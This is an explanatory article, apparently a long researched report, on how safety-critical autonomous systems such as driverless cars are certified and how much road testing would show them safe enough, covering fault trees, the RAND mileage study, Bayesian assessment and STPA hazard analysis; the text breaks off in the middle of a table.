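# Safety-critical autonomous systems: are they deployed faster than their failures are understood?

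## What does certifying an autonomous system involve, and what do critics say is missing?

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses and carries out actions in its task without continuous human control. Examples include driverless taxis, aircraft functions that act without the pilot, and medical devices that adjust a treatment on their own. Such a system is safety-critical when its failure can injure people or damage property or the environment. Many newer systems contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that engineers wrote. Companies already run some of these systems among the public, and engineers, regulators and accident investigators disagree about whether anyone understood, before release, how the systems would fail or how often.

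Certification is a formal finding by an authority, or its delegate, that a product meets stated safety requirements. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) points out that this assessment is legal rather than scientific, since the examiner checks whether the product conforms to rules. Certification has a strong record in aviation. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a consensus study by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, puts the fatality risk of commercial jets in 2022 at 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who took one flight a day would go about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

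### The basic terms

Suppose a driverless car comes up behind a school bus that has stopped to let children off. The bus's red lights are flashing and a stop arm extends from its side. In the United States, these signals require the traffic behind to stop. A requirement is a statement of what the system must do. In this case, the car must stop behind the bus and stay there until the lights go off and the arm folds back. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. The car moving past the bus at 25 miles an hour is a hazard even if no child steps out.

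A failure mode is a specific way the system can fail to do what safety requires. The vision software may label the bus as a parked lorry, or recognise the bus but miss its flashing lights. The planning software may treat the stop like one at a stop sign and move off after two seconds. The operating domain, formally the "operational design domain", is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is meant to work. If that domain includes suburban streets on weekday mornings, it includes school buses, even if no one has listed them.

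Reliability and safety are different properties. Fisher and colleagues define software as reliable to the extent that it consistently meets its requirements. The National Academies committee, adapting an international guide, defines risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and considers a system safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates. If nobody wrote a requirement to stop for school buses, a car could drive past every stopped bus and still be reliable, even though it is dangerous. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, safety engineers at MIT, hold that in many, perhaps most, software-related accidents, the software did what its specification required, but the specification was wrong.

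### From hazard to approval

Certification begins with a list of hazards. Applicants who follow the US Federal Aviation Administration's current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), look for failures of functions in the whole aeroplane, then in each system, then in the equipment. They grade each failure by its effect, up to "catastrophic". An engineer who did the same for a self-driving car would put "passes a stopped school bus" near the top of the scale, because a child could die.

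Engineers have two standard tools for the next job, tracing causes. One, the fault tree, starts from the unwanted event and works down to whatever could cause it. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1* (1982) calls this the "how could it happen" approach. If the event is "car passes stopped bus," the analyst might draw three branches: the sensors do not report the bus, the planner receives a correct report and proceeds anyway, or the brakes do not respond. Any one of these is enough, so the analyst joins them with an OR and, when their probabilities are small, adds the probabilities. The sensor branch may require both the camera and the lidar (a laser rangefinder) to miss the bus. The analyst joins those two failures with an AND and multiplies their probabilities.

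Suppose, with invented figures, that the camera misses one bus in 1,000 and the lidar independently misses one in 1,000. Both then miss the same bus one time in a million. If the planner errs once in 100,000 approaches and the brakes almost never fail, the top event has a probability of about 1.1 in 100,000, nearly all of it from the planner. Multiplying the two sensors' miss rates is valid only if their misses are independent. If one approach in 10,000 takes place in fog thick enough to defeat both sensors, the joint miss rate is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the rate used in the tree. Engineers call this a common cause failure, and it is a frequent reason that calculations understate risk.

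Failure modes and effects analysis, or FMEA, works from the bottom up. The engineer lists each way a component can fail and traces the effect on the whole machine. An entry for the front camera might read: mud on the lens; lower half of the image dark; stop arm invisible; car does not stop. The engineer then rates the failure's severity and likelihood and adds a safeguard, such as a check for dirt that makes the car pull over. FMEA is better than a fault tree at finding small faults that nobody had connected with an accident, but worse at finding combinations. With both methods, the calculated rate leaves out any cause that no one wrote down.

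Once engineers have identified the causes, they set a target rate for each hazard and design to meet it. Aviation adds a rule that applies regardless of probability. Under the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), which the agency replaced in 2024, designers had to assume that any single element could fail during any one flight, and that the aeroplane must still be able to fly on and land safely. This leads to redundancy, such as a second hydraulic line or, in the car, a second braking circuit.

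Verification then checks that the team built the system to its specification, and validation checks that the specification was the right one. For example, verification would test whether a car stops ten metres behind every bus its software reports, while validation would examine whether ten metres is enough to protect the children who cross there. In many industries, the developer presents the results in a safety case, a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Approval comes at the end, but regulators get involved at different stages. According to the National Academies, the FAA generally takes part early in the development of a safety system, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates the safety of American cars, more often does so near the end. American carmakers also declare their own compliance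 with vehicle standards, and NHTSA checks afterwards, an arrangement known as self-certification.

### Where "one in a billion" comes from

For a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system the usual ceiling is one per billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. Regulators got there by dividing an accident record by a guess. Past experience suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes, and roughly a tenth of those came from failures in the aeroplane's systems, which gives 10⁻⁷. New designs should do no worse. But nobody can tell whether an aeroplane meets that total until someone has analysed every system on it, so regulators supposed that a large aeroplane has about a hundred potential catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

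10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

Europe's regulators describe the figure of one hundred as an arbitrary assumption. Britain's military aviation authority gives the same two figures, 10⁻⁷ and about one hundred, in *Regulatory Article 1230*. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Difference between software reliability and astrology* quotes the assumption from *Systematic Safety*, a book by E. Lloyd and W. Tye that the Civil Aviation Authority in London published in 1982.

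The ceiling applies to each failure condition separately, not to the aeroplane as a whole. Two hundred aircraft that each fly 150,000 hours accumulate 30 million hours. A failure condition exactly at the limit then has about a 3 per cent chance of occurring at all in the life of that fleet, which is what regulators mean by "extremely improbable". A hundred such conditions would together produce about three accidents.

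None of this derivation automatically applies to cars, because the accident record, the number of ways to fail and the tolerable risk all differ. The National Academies committee says that engineers, companies, regulators and the public must determine the tolerable risk through dialogue.

### What a learned component changes

The classical sequence assumes that someone can write down what each part should do. This is hard but feasible for a brake controller, but nobody has managed to do it for "school bus" or "pedestrian" in terms of camera pixels. According to the National Academies, the specification of a learned component is its set of training examples, which is always incomplete because no one can collect every combination of camera image and lidar scan. Engineers have to assume that an input between two training examples will get a response between the two correct responses. A yellow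 bus at sunset may well fall between examples of the same bus at noon and at dusk, but a short white school van half hidden by a hedge may not fall between any examples.

Engineers cannot find gaps by reading the program either, as they might with ordinary code, because the vision network in a car consists of millions or billions of numerical parameters set by training. Tests sometimes reveal odd dependencies. Developers of a system for telling bears from dogs found that it was using snow in the background as evidence of a bear. The National Academies also reproduce an experiment in which researchers altered a photograph of a school bus so slightly that the two versions look identical, and AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled the altered one an ostrich. The researchers computed the alteration deliberately, and the network is now very old, so the result does not show how often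 a car will misread a bus in traffic. It is still a problem for testers, who ordinarily take a correct response to one image as evidence about others that look the same.

Software updates also make certification difficult. Most regulated industries require manufacturers to control versions and to test and re-certify after a change, assuming that changes are occasional. The National Academies committee argues that a system on public roads needs frequent updates. New kinds of vehicle and obstacle will keep appearing, and the developer has to detect them, gather data on them and retrain the network. Retraining can also change behaviour in situations unrelated to the reason for it, so a school-bus test that the car passed before retraining may not show how it will behave afterwards.

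The committee recommends safeguards for learned components rather than ruling them out. Developers should divide the operating domain into scenarios and give each its own training data and accuracy target, so that they do not neglect rare but deadly situations in favour of common ones. A separate team should collect the test data. The rest of the car should allow for errors in perception. For example, if the vision component cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the car should slow down and approach until it can.

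### What the critics claim

Critics of early deployment make several complaints that are easy to confuse because all of them can apply to the same system. Each complaint needs different evidence and a different remedy.

One complaint is that nobody has demonstrated the failure rate. The National Academies committee notes that the best image classifier it cites is right 97.0 per cent of the time on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, whereas an algorithmic part of a safety-critical system commonly has to meet an error rate of 10⁻⁹. The comparison is loose because the first figure, from a 2019 paper, counts errors per photograph, while aviation's target counts failures per hour of a whole function with its backups. A car approaching a bus films it many times and can recover from a bad frame, although if fog or an unusual paint scheme caused the first error, it will probably cause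 the next one too. The committee is still right that the surrounding system has to make up a very large shortfall, and that somebody must show that it does. The amount of driving needed to show this statistically grows as the failures get rarer.

Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, concludes that testing and certification need "significantly more effort" and that the field must still set a limit on the use of simulation for validation. Her source is *Systems Engineering & Safety-Critical AI*, a set of slides that starts from Californian crash data for 2022 and 2023. The slides present her conclusions without the supporting analysis, so they show what her position is but are weaker evidence that it is correct.

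Critics also complain that nobody knows the failure modes. Leveson and Thomas argue that standard certification analyses date from an age of electromechanical parts and look for components that break, while software-related accidents happen in ways the analysts had ruled out or overlooked. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has stressed that roads present so many different rare situations that a developer can fix them one at a time for years and still meet new ones. The National Academies committee sees a problem with the safeguards themselves. A careful developer adds one detector that raises an alarm when an object is unlike anything in training, and another for when the car has left its operating domain. Engineers can estimate the novelty detector's accuracy only on novelties they already have, and must assume that future ones will be similar. The committee found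 that nobody can check this assumption before deployment. More tests of the same kind would not help, because they would rely on the same assumption.

Critics also find fault with rules and institutions. Fisher and colleagues wrote in 2020 that most existing standards said little, if anything, about autonomy. Five years later, a National Academies committee reported that many current standards for safety-related systems still did not directly consider machine learning, and that some domain standards forbade certain uses of it. The committee wants manufacturers to "demonstrate and/or prove" sufficient safety before broad use, instead of the current model of investigating after accidents. It also asserts that machine-learning researchers' readiness to enter safety-critical fields has already led to the public deployment of systems without assurance of the properties that keep people safe. This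 claim is a consensus judgement, not a measurement, and the report describes knowledge as of the end of 2024. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also supports work on the risks of AI, funded the report under a contract.

There are few figures on how often developers certify autonomous systems. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports that 24 per cent of the systems in its survey had gone through certification and that 26 per cent of the autonomous components were part of a certified system. The survey ran from April to June 2019, six years before publication. The researchers invited their own contacts, mailing lists and more than 300 research-paper authors; 110 people qualified, and 41 answered the question about certification. This was a convenience sample, and even with a random sample of 41, the true share could plausibly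 be anywhere from about 14 to 39 per cent.

The makeup of the survey sample matters more than its size. Forty per cent of respondents worked in the space industry and 9 per cent in the automotive industry, and only 12 per cent of the 58 components they described used machine learning. Those who reported certification named NASA standards, a security configuration guide or an internal standard of their own, so "certified" did not always mean that an outside authority had examined the product. Forty-five per cent of respondents rated a failure of their application as catastrophic or hazardous. The survey supports the claim that certification was the exception in 2019 among developers drawn largely from space, aviation and defence, even though much of their work was dangerous. It cannot support a figure for driverless cars, machine-learning components or current practice.

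### The case for judging by the record

Companies that operate driverless fleets, and some researchers who study crash data, argue that a safety assessment should measure harm, and that the best measure is performance in service. They would divide the number of injuries by the exposure (the amount of use, such as miles driven) and compare the result with that of human drivers on the same roads. This approach fits the definition of safety as risk below a tolerable level, which does not require anyone to be able to explain the machine. It also avoids the weakness of fault trees and FMEA, because the count includes a crash whether or not an analyst foresaw its cause. Aviation's own target is also based on a service record. And if the machines do crash less than people, waiting for complete analysis would mean more crashes in the meantime.

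Critics reply that an average can hide rare failures. A fleet can have fewer injuries per mile than human drivers and still pass stopped school buses, because encounters with school buses make up a tiny share of its miles. The safety record also accumulates only after release, so people on the road are exposed to the risk while it is gathered, and it describes only the software and streets that produced it. An operator that retrains the network or enters a city with snow needs some further reason to think the old rate still applies. A fleet quickly gathers enough evidence about frequent, minor collisions to make a persuasive case, but it may have to drive a very long way before the absence of a rare event, such as the death of a child beside a bus, is meaningful evidence of safety.

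## How much testing would show that an autonomous system is safe enough?

A test fleet that drives many miles without killing anyone has produced some evidence of safety, and elementary probability shows how strong that evidence is. Suppose a driverless car has a fixed probability p of a fatal failure in each mile, independent of every other mile. The probability that it drives one mile without a fatal failure is 1 − p, and the probability that it drives n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a million, the car has about a 37 per cent chance of driving a million miles without a fatal failure, and about a 5 per cent chance of driving three million.

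An assessor who sees three million clean miles can therefore argue backwards. Either the failure rate is below one in a million, or the car has had a run of luck that would come to such a car at most one time in twenty. Statisticians call this 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in a million. For any other rate, the assessor sets (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solves for n:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

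The approximation works because ln 0.05 is very nearly −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. The car must therefore drive without failure for about three times the average distance between failures that the limit allows. The 95 per cent is how reliably the test rejects a bad car, not the probability that this particular car is good.

### The 34-year test

Engineers faced this calculation with aircraft software long before driverless cars. Aviation's limit is one failure per billion flight hours, and showing that a system meets it would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. Ten thousand copies of the system running day and night would accumulate 87.6 million hours a year, so the test would take about 34 years.

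In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993), at NASA's Langley Research Center, considered a stricter requirement: a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, or 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. They calculated that testers running 10,000 copies would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. They added that fault-tolerant systems cost so much that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies, which would increase the average wait to about 114,000 years.

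In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London reached a similar conclusion about what they called ultra-high dependability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* discusses their finding alongside an oddity in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics. One part of the standard highly recommends statistical testing for software at the most demanding safety level, while another states that testers can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood describes the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically as "relatively modest".

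### The RAND mileage study

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the argument to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Kalra and Paddock put that rate into the zero-failure formula and got 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving all day, every day, at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to drive that far. Google's fleet covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015, less than half a per cent of the distance.

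Even 275 million miles is an optimistic figure, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. A car ten times as safe as human drivers would still have about a one-in-four chance of a fatal failure over that distance. If one death occurs, the distance needed to support the same claim rises to about 435 million miles.

The claim is also weak, because it only places the car's fatality rate at or below the human rate. Companies usually want to say that their cars are better than human drivers. The two rates may be close, so the assessor has to count enough deaths to separate a real difference from chance. Kalra and Paddock considered a car whose true fatality rate was 20 per cent below the human rate. A test of 5 billion miles would detect the improvement only half the time. Raising the chance of detection, called the test's power, to 80 per cent would take 11 billion miles, or about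 five centuries for the same 100 cars. About 99 people would die over that distance, compared with about 124 if humans were driving. Detecting a 5 per cent improvement would take 215 billion miles.

The distances shrink quickly for less severe harm, as Kalra and Paddock's results show:

| What the test must show with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
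|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% of its true value | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Some of the distances in the two right-hand columns are within reach of a realistic test programme, which people overlook when they cite the study as proof that driving can never demonstrate safety. Others cite a low crash rate as proof that a car rarely kills, but this overlooks the left-hand column and assumes that fatal crashes fall along with minor ones.

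Exposure can also be measured in encounters with a specific hazard. Suppose a regulator wants to know that a car illegally passes fewer than one in 1,000 stopped school buses. Under the formula, the car must handle 3,000 encounters without a violation. If a car met a stopped bus once every 5,000 miles, an invented figure, the fleet would need 15 million miles of ordinary driving, or far fewer if the testers sent cars along bus routes at the right time of day. This is feasible before release if the testers have identified school buses as a hazard to test.

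Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as known and fixed, which makes their mileages too small. The rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car may have to beat a rate that falls during testing. Many crashes and injuries also go unreported. The benchmark includes motorcycles, whose riders die at about twenty times the overall rate per mile. Excluding motorcycles lowers the human rate and lengthens the test.

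Less strict standards would shorten the test. Carmakers sometimes accept 50 per cent confidence for components, which would cut the distance a car must drive without a failure to about 64 million miles, but a car exactly at the safety limit would pass half the time. Kalra and Paddock also say that society might only require the car to be not much worse than a human driver, which can take fewer miles to show if the car is in fact better.

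### Giving credit for what engineers already know

The classical calculation ignores what engineers know about a design before it reaches the road, so it gives the same 275 million miles for a car with three independent braking systems as for a hastily built prototype. Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge. The assessor treats the failure rate as uncertain, assigns probabilities to its possible values before the test (the "prior"), and revises them as the car accumulates miles without a failure.

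A full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, but no engineer has grounds for so much detail, so analysts usually choose a mathematically convenient curve. The choice hardly matters when a test has produced hundreds of failures, but it can determine the result when a test has produced none.

In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu, Strigini and colleagues adapted conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as "I am 90 per cent confident that the car meets its engineering goal". The goal is the developers' target failure rate, e, which is much stricter than p, the rate the assessor wants to claim after the test. In the researchers' example, p is the human fatality rate and e is a hundred times lower. The method considers every prior consistent with the stated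 belief and uses the one that leaves the assessor least confident after the test.

For a test without failures, this worst prior has two points. It puts the 90 per cent at e, because a car that meets the goal is least likely to produce a clean record at that rate. It puts the other 10 per cent just above p, because a car that barely misses the required rate is more likely to produce a clean record than any other unacceptable car, and so is the hardest to rule out.

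The mileage follows in a few lines. Call the prior confidence t and the confidence wanted after the test c. A good car at e produces n clean miles with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, and a bad one at p with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of these two:

c/(1 − c) = t/(1 − t) × [(1 − e)/(1 − p)]ⁿ

For very small rates, the last factor is close to exp[(p − e)n]. Taking logarithms gives

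n ≈ ln[ (c/(1 − c)) × ((1 − t)/t) ] ÷ (p − e)

With c at 95 per cent, c/(1 − c) is 19. If t is 90 per cent, (1 − t)/t is one ninth, and dividing the logarithm of 19/9, about 0.75, by 1.08 × 10⁻⁸ gives 69 million miles. If t is 10 per cent, the logarithm of 171 is about 5.14, and the car has to drive 476 million miles. Depending on t, conservative inference can therefore require about a quarter of RAND's distance or about 1.7 times RAND's distance. An assessor who thinks the goal is as likely as not to be met sets t at 50 per cent and needs about 273 million miles, almost exactly the RAND figure.

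The same formula shows how much the result depends on the prior. At t = 95 per cent it gives zero miles, because the assessor already had the required confidence before testing began. The 69 million miles in the favourable case raise the assessor's confidence from 90 to 95 per cent, and the initial 90 per cent came from other sources. The method also limits what testing can show. As p approaches e, the denominator approaches zero, and no number of clean miles supports a claim stricter than the goal.

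Prior confidence in a car's safety no longer shortens the test once the record includes deaths. Zhao and colleagues took RAND's 5-billion-mile case, in which about 43 people would die, and calculated the distance needed to support the same claim under the conservative method. With 90 per cent prior confidence, it was 79 billion miles, about sixteen times as far. Forty-three deaths are hard to reconcile with the belief that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers.

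### What could justify 90 per cent?

The 90 per cent in the example refers to a rate of about one fatality per 9 billion miles. Somebody has to give reasons for believing in it before any road test.

The best reason Zhao and colleagues offer for initial confidence in a system's safety is its architecture. A developer can pair the learned components with a simpler safety subsystem, such as one that brings the car to a controlled stop, and build it without machine learning so that engineers can check it by conventional methods. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest basing the starting probability that a system has no safety faults on earlier systems. Among similar systems that passed similar checks, they would use the fraction that proved free of such faults after long operation. Failure-free runs in simulation could then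 raise this probability, to the extent that the simulator deserves trust.

This is reasonable for a protection system in a nuclear plant, because similar systems have been in service for decades. Driverless cars have no similar predecessors with billions of miles each, so the historical fraction has to come from other kinds of machine. The subsystem also has to detect when it should act. A monitor that can stop the car in two seconds won't help if it relies on the same camera image in which the main software misclassified a school bus as a parked lorry. The subsystem's success rate also depends on which emergencies the learned components leave for it to handle, and these change whenever the developer retrains those components.

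In 2019 Zhao and colleagues wrote that supporting prior beliefs strong enough for the reliability people now want from driverless cars was an unsolved problem. Their method, conservative inference, works for more modest requirements. For example, a machine on an industrial site might have a goal of one failure in 10,000 miles and a required rate of one in 1,000. If an assessor is already 90 per cent confident that the machine meets the goal, the test takes fewer than 1,000 miles without a failure, compared with about 3,000 under the classical formula. Either distance can be driven in a few weeks. For road deaths, the method mainly shows an assessor how much of the safety claim rests on evidence other than driving.

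### Are the miles independent?

Both calculations multiply probabilities mile by mile, which assumes that each mile is independent and carries the same risk of failure. Real failures come in clusters. A car that misreads the temporary lane markings at a roadworks will probably misread them again on the next pass, and other cars in the fleet may do the same because they all run the same software.

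*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines what happens when an assessor is not certain that test results are independent. Its model adds the probability that one failure directly follows another, and lets the assessor state, for example, a 5 per cent belief that failures cluster. In one example, the assessor begins 75 per cent confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. As the system passes more tests without a failure, the confidence that the method can guarantee first rises and then, oddly, falls.

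A long run of clean tests can be grounds for suspicion if the outcomes might not be independent. In the worst case, they are perfectly correlated, so the system fails either every test or none under the test conditions. Once such a system passes the first test, it passes all the rest, so a longer clean record is no evidence against this possibility. But each further clean test makes it slightly less likely that the system is an ordinary good one with a small but real failure rate, because such a system should eventually have failed at least once. After enough tests, perfect correlation becomes a more plausible explanation relative to ordinary good performance. In practice, the test cases might have been too easy, or nobody might have been detecting the failures.

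For a car with a goal near one death in 10 billion miles, this decline would take billions of miles to matter. The doubt limits confidence sooner. Even in the most favourable case, a system that might be entirely free of faults, the confidence that the method guarantees cannot rise above roughly t/(t + d), where d is the belief in clustering. With t at 90 per cent and d at 5 per cent, the ceiling is 94.7 per cent, so a clean record of any length would fall short of 95. These are worst-case bounds, and an assessor could lower d with good evidence that the test routes were varied and the failure detection was sound, but that evidence would then matter as much as the length of the test.

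### Are the conditions constant?

The formulas also assume that the roads in the test resemble the roads in service. Suppose a fleet completes its 275 million miles in a dry city and then moves to one where 1 per cent of its driving is in snow. If the cars have one fatal failure per million snowy miles, again an invented rate, snow alone adds one death per 100 million miles overall, which is close to the entire human rate. The dry-city test would not have measured this risk.

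A developer can also collect easy miles. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of driving on empty roads, where no other road user challenges the car's decisions. The three researchers worked at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, and were proposing their own mathematical safety model as an alternative to counting miles, so they had an interest in showing the count's weakness. Their objection still holds. RAND's benchmark averages over all American roads and all weather, so test results can be compared with it only if the mix of driving is similar or the assessor corrects for the difference.

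Strigini has since defended the RAND calculation while acknowledging these limits. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2025) quotes him as saying that the study assumes an unchanging system used in an unchanging way, and that its conclusion is right. When those assumptions fail, more evidence is usually needed, so RAND's figures remain useful as a lower bound on the amount of driving required if driving is the only source of evidence.

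### What an update does to old evidence

Each software update raises the question of whether the accumulated miles still count. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues take the hardest line. They wanted a fatality rate of one per billion hours, which they put at 30 billion miles of testing, and argued that changing a single line of the planning software would mean starting again, because nobody could know whether the change had introduced a new failure. (Their 30 billion is also on the low side. It covers only one average interval between failures, and 95 per cent confidence would take about 90 billion.)

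Restarting from zero throws away real information, since a new version usually shares most of its code, sensors and training data with the old one. Counting all the old miles in full is no better, because it assumes that the update did no harm. The 2020 paper by Zhao and colleagues gives a way to work between these extremes. Version A has driven 69 million clean miles, enough for 95 per cent confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver. The company now releases version B, and the assessor states how confident he or she is that B is no worse than A. The distance that B must drive cleanly to earn the same claim depends heavily on the answer:

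| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further clean miles needed on B |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

One percentage point of doubt adds 19 million miles to the distance B must drive. At 80 per cent, B needs more than twice the distance that A did, even though A's clean record counts in B's favour. This is because the assessor began with a 90 per cent belief that A met a very strict goal, and that belief carries over to B only through B's resemblance to A. At 80 per cent, a very long clean record for A eventually increases the distance B must drive, because the worst case consistent with the assessor's beliefs is then that A was nearly perfect and the update made it less safe.

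The same calculation applies if B is the same car in a new city. The confidence is then confidence that the new city's roads are no more dangerous for the car than the old city's.

Doubt about a system's safety grows with each software update. If an assessor is 99 per cent confident that each of ten updates did not make the car less safe, and the doubts are independent, the confidence that none of them did is about 90 per cent. A company that releases software every few weeks would release ten updates within a year.

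Regulators are familiar with "no worse than before" arguments. American medical-device makers argue that a product is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, and European railway engineers argue that a new system is "globally at least equivalent" to the old. Littlewood and colleagues gave such arguments a conservative Bayesian form in 2020, as Salako and Zhao recount, and Salako and colleagues extended it to a wider range of cases in 2021. An assessor can use this work to determine what follows from 99 per cent confidence in an update, but needs other evidence to justify that confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest accelerated simulator runs before release, limits on how the network may change in training, and libraries of regression tests, which repeat situations the car has already handled. Regression tests may still miss a side effect of retraining.

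### Can the trend stand in for the test?

Another approach allows for changes to the software and measures how fast it improves. Reliability growth models, which date from the early 1970s, assume that a program contains a number of faults, each causing failures at random times. As programmers repair the faults that appear, the intervals between failures tend to lengthen. The analyst fits a curve to these intervals and extrapolates it to estimate the current version's reliability without testing that version from scratch.

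Butler and Finelli asked whether repairing bugs during testing could make it practical to show that aircraft software is safe enough, using data from an experiment with six programs. In one program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. They required a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, which is less than 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input for a system that handles ten inputs a second. If the trend continued perfectly, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The remaining faults would cause failures so rarely that finding them would take as long as testing the finished product.

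Growth models do better with frequent events. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, had to report its disengagements to the state of California. A disengagement occurs when control passes from the car to the human driver supervising it. Zhao and colleagues fitted growth models to 528 disengagements over 51 months and, after each one, forecast the median distance to the next. They compared the forecasts with the actual distances and found that most models were biased, some towards optimism and others towards pessimism. They then recalibrated the models, using the errors in earlier forecasts to correct later ones, which sharply reduced the bias in most cases. By the end of the series, the better models gave similar forecasts, with a median of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles.

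The models did reasonably well in this check. However, Waymo's reports gave monthly totals, so the researchers placed the disengagements at random points within each month, and repeated this to see whether the placement mattered. The check is therefore stronger evidence that the models followed the monthly trend than that they could forecast individual gaps between disengagements.

The forecasts are useful to a company planning its test programme. They are weaker evidence of safety, partly because American drivers average about 92 million miles between deaths, some 12,000 times the distance between Waymo's disengagements in that period. Disengagements also don't reliably measure danger, since a nervous supervisor may take over when nothing is wrong, and a dangerous moment may pass unnoticed. As the car improves, the supervisor has less reason to pay attention and may intervene less simply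 because of inattention. A company that regulators or investors judge by disengagements also has an incentive to reduce them, whether or not the car gets safer.

Even a complete and accurate record of dangerous events would not test the latest update. A falling trend over 51 months can include individual releases that made the car worse, and a model fitted to earlier releases cannot account for a fault introduced by the newest one. The forecast stays favourable until that fault causes a failure on the road. Zhao and colleagues see a more limited use for growth models, which is to supply the prior in a conservative Bayesian calculation. The developer would first have to remove false alarms from the disengagement logs and add the dangerous moments that nobody recorded. The developer would then have to show, over a long series of forecasts, that predictions the model made with 99 per cent confidence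 were right about 99 times in 100. Analysts have rarely checked growth models at that level of confidence.

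## Why is it hard to list the ways a learned system can fail?

Testers can send a car past 3,000 stopped school buses only if somebody has listed school buses as a hazard. Engineers have long made such lists with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault trees, which suit parts that break. A brake hose can leak, burst or clog, and records from thousands of similar hoses show how often each happens. A vision network can label a school bus as a parked lorry without anything having broken, because it is still running the computation it learned in training.

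### Accidents in which nothing breaks

A car-hire company in coastal Washington state once fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When customers drove onto the local ferries and switched off their engines, the movement of the ferries triggered the device. Ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. Leveson and Thomas (2018) use the case in *STPA Handbook* as an example in which no part of the car had failed. A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) of the device would list "does not disable a stolen car" and "disables a car at random", but an analyst who studies only the car has no reason to consider what happens on a ferry.

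The handbook explains the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in a similar way. As the landing legs unfolded, they shook their touchdown sensors and set off false signals. The software was not required to ignore such signals, so it shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

FMEA and fault trees divide a machine into parts or events, study these separately and combine the results. Leveson and Thomas point out that this works only if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as they do in the machine, and do not affect each other through feedback loops. They accept that older electromechanical machines came close enough to meeting these conditions. Software connects parts that used to be separate, so a sensor in a landing leg can now stop an engine. The software may also have met every requirement its engineers received, in which case the fault lies in the requirements.

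Leveson and Thomas also hold that software failures, unlike those of a hose, are not random events with probabilities. This is too strong if it means that software has no failure rate. A car meets situations more or less at random, so a fault in its software will cause trouble at some average rate on a given set of roads, and the mileage formulas depend on this. But the rate depends on the roads as well as the software, so an engineer cannot look it up in a catalogue of parts.

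### A hazard analysis based on control

Leveson and Thomas's alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), looks for commands that would be dangerous in some situation, whether or not anything has broken. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) starts the analysis for a car whose controls accelerate, brake and steer. STPA's four steps also work for a driverless car behind a school bus.

In STPA, the analyst first names the losses to prevent, such as death or serious injury, and then the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the whole car, such as moving past a school bus whose stop arm is out. A camera failure is only a possible cause of that hazard. Inverting the hazard gives a safety constraint that the car must stay behind the bus until the arm folds back.

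In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram that shows which people and components control which others and what information they get back. The driving software controls the brakes, motor and steering, and receives data from the cameras, lidar and wheel sensors. It uses this data to keep an estimate of what is happening on the road, including whether the bus is still loading. Leveson and Thomas call this estimate the process model. The diagram also includes a remote assistant, an employee who answers queries the car sends over a data link and whose understanding of the scene may differ from the software's estimate.

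The third step goes through each command and asks how it could be unsafe. STPA recognises four ways, shown here for the brakes:

| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The software does not brake for a bus with its arm out |
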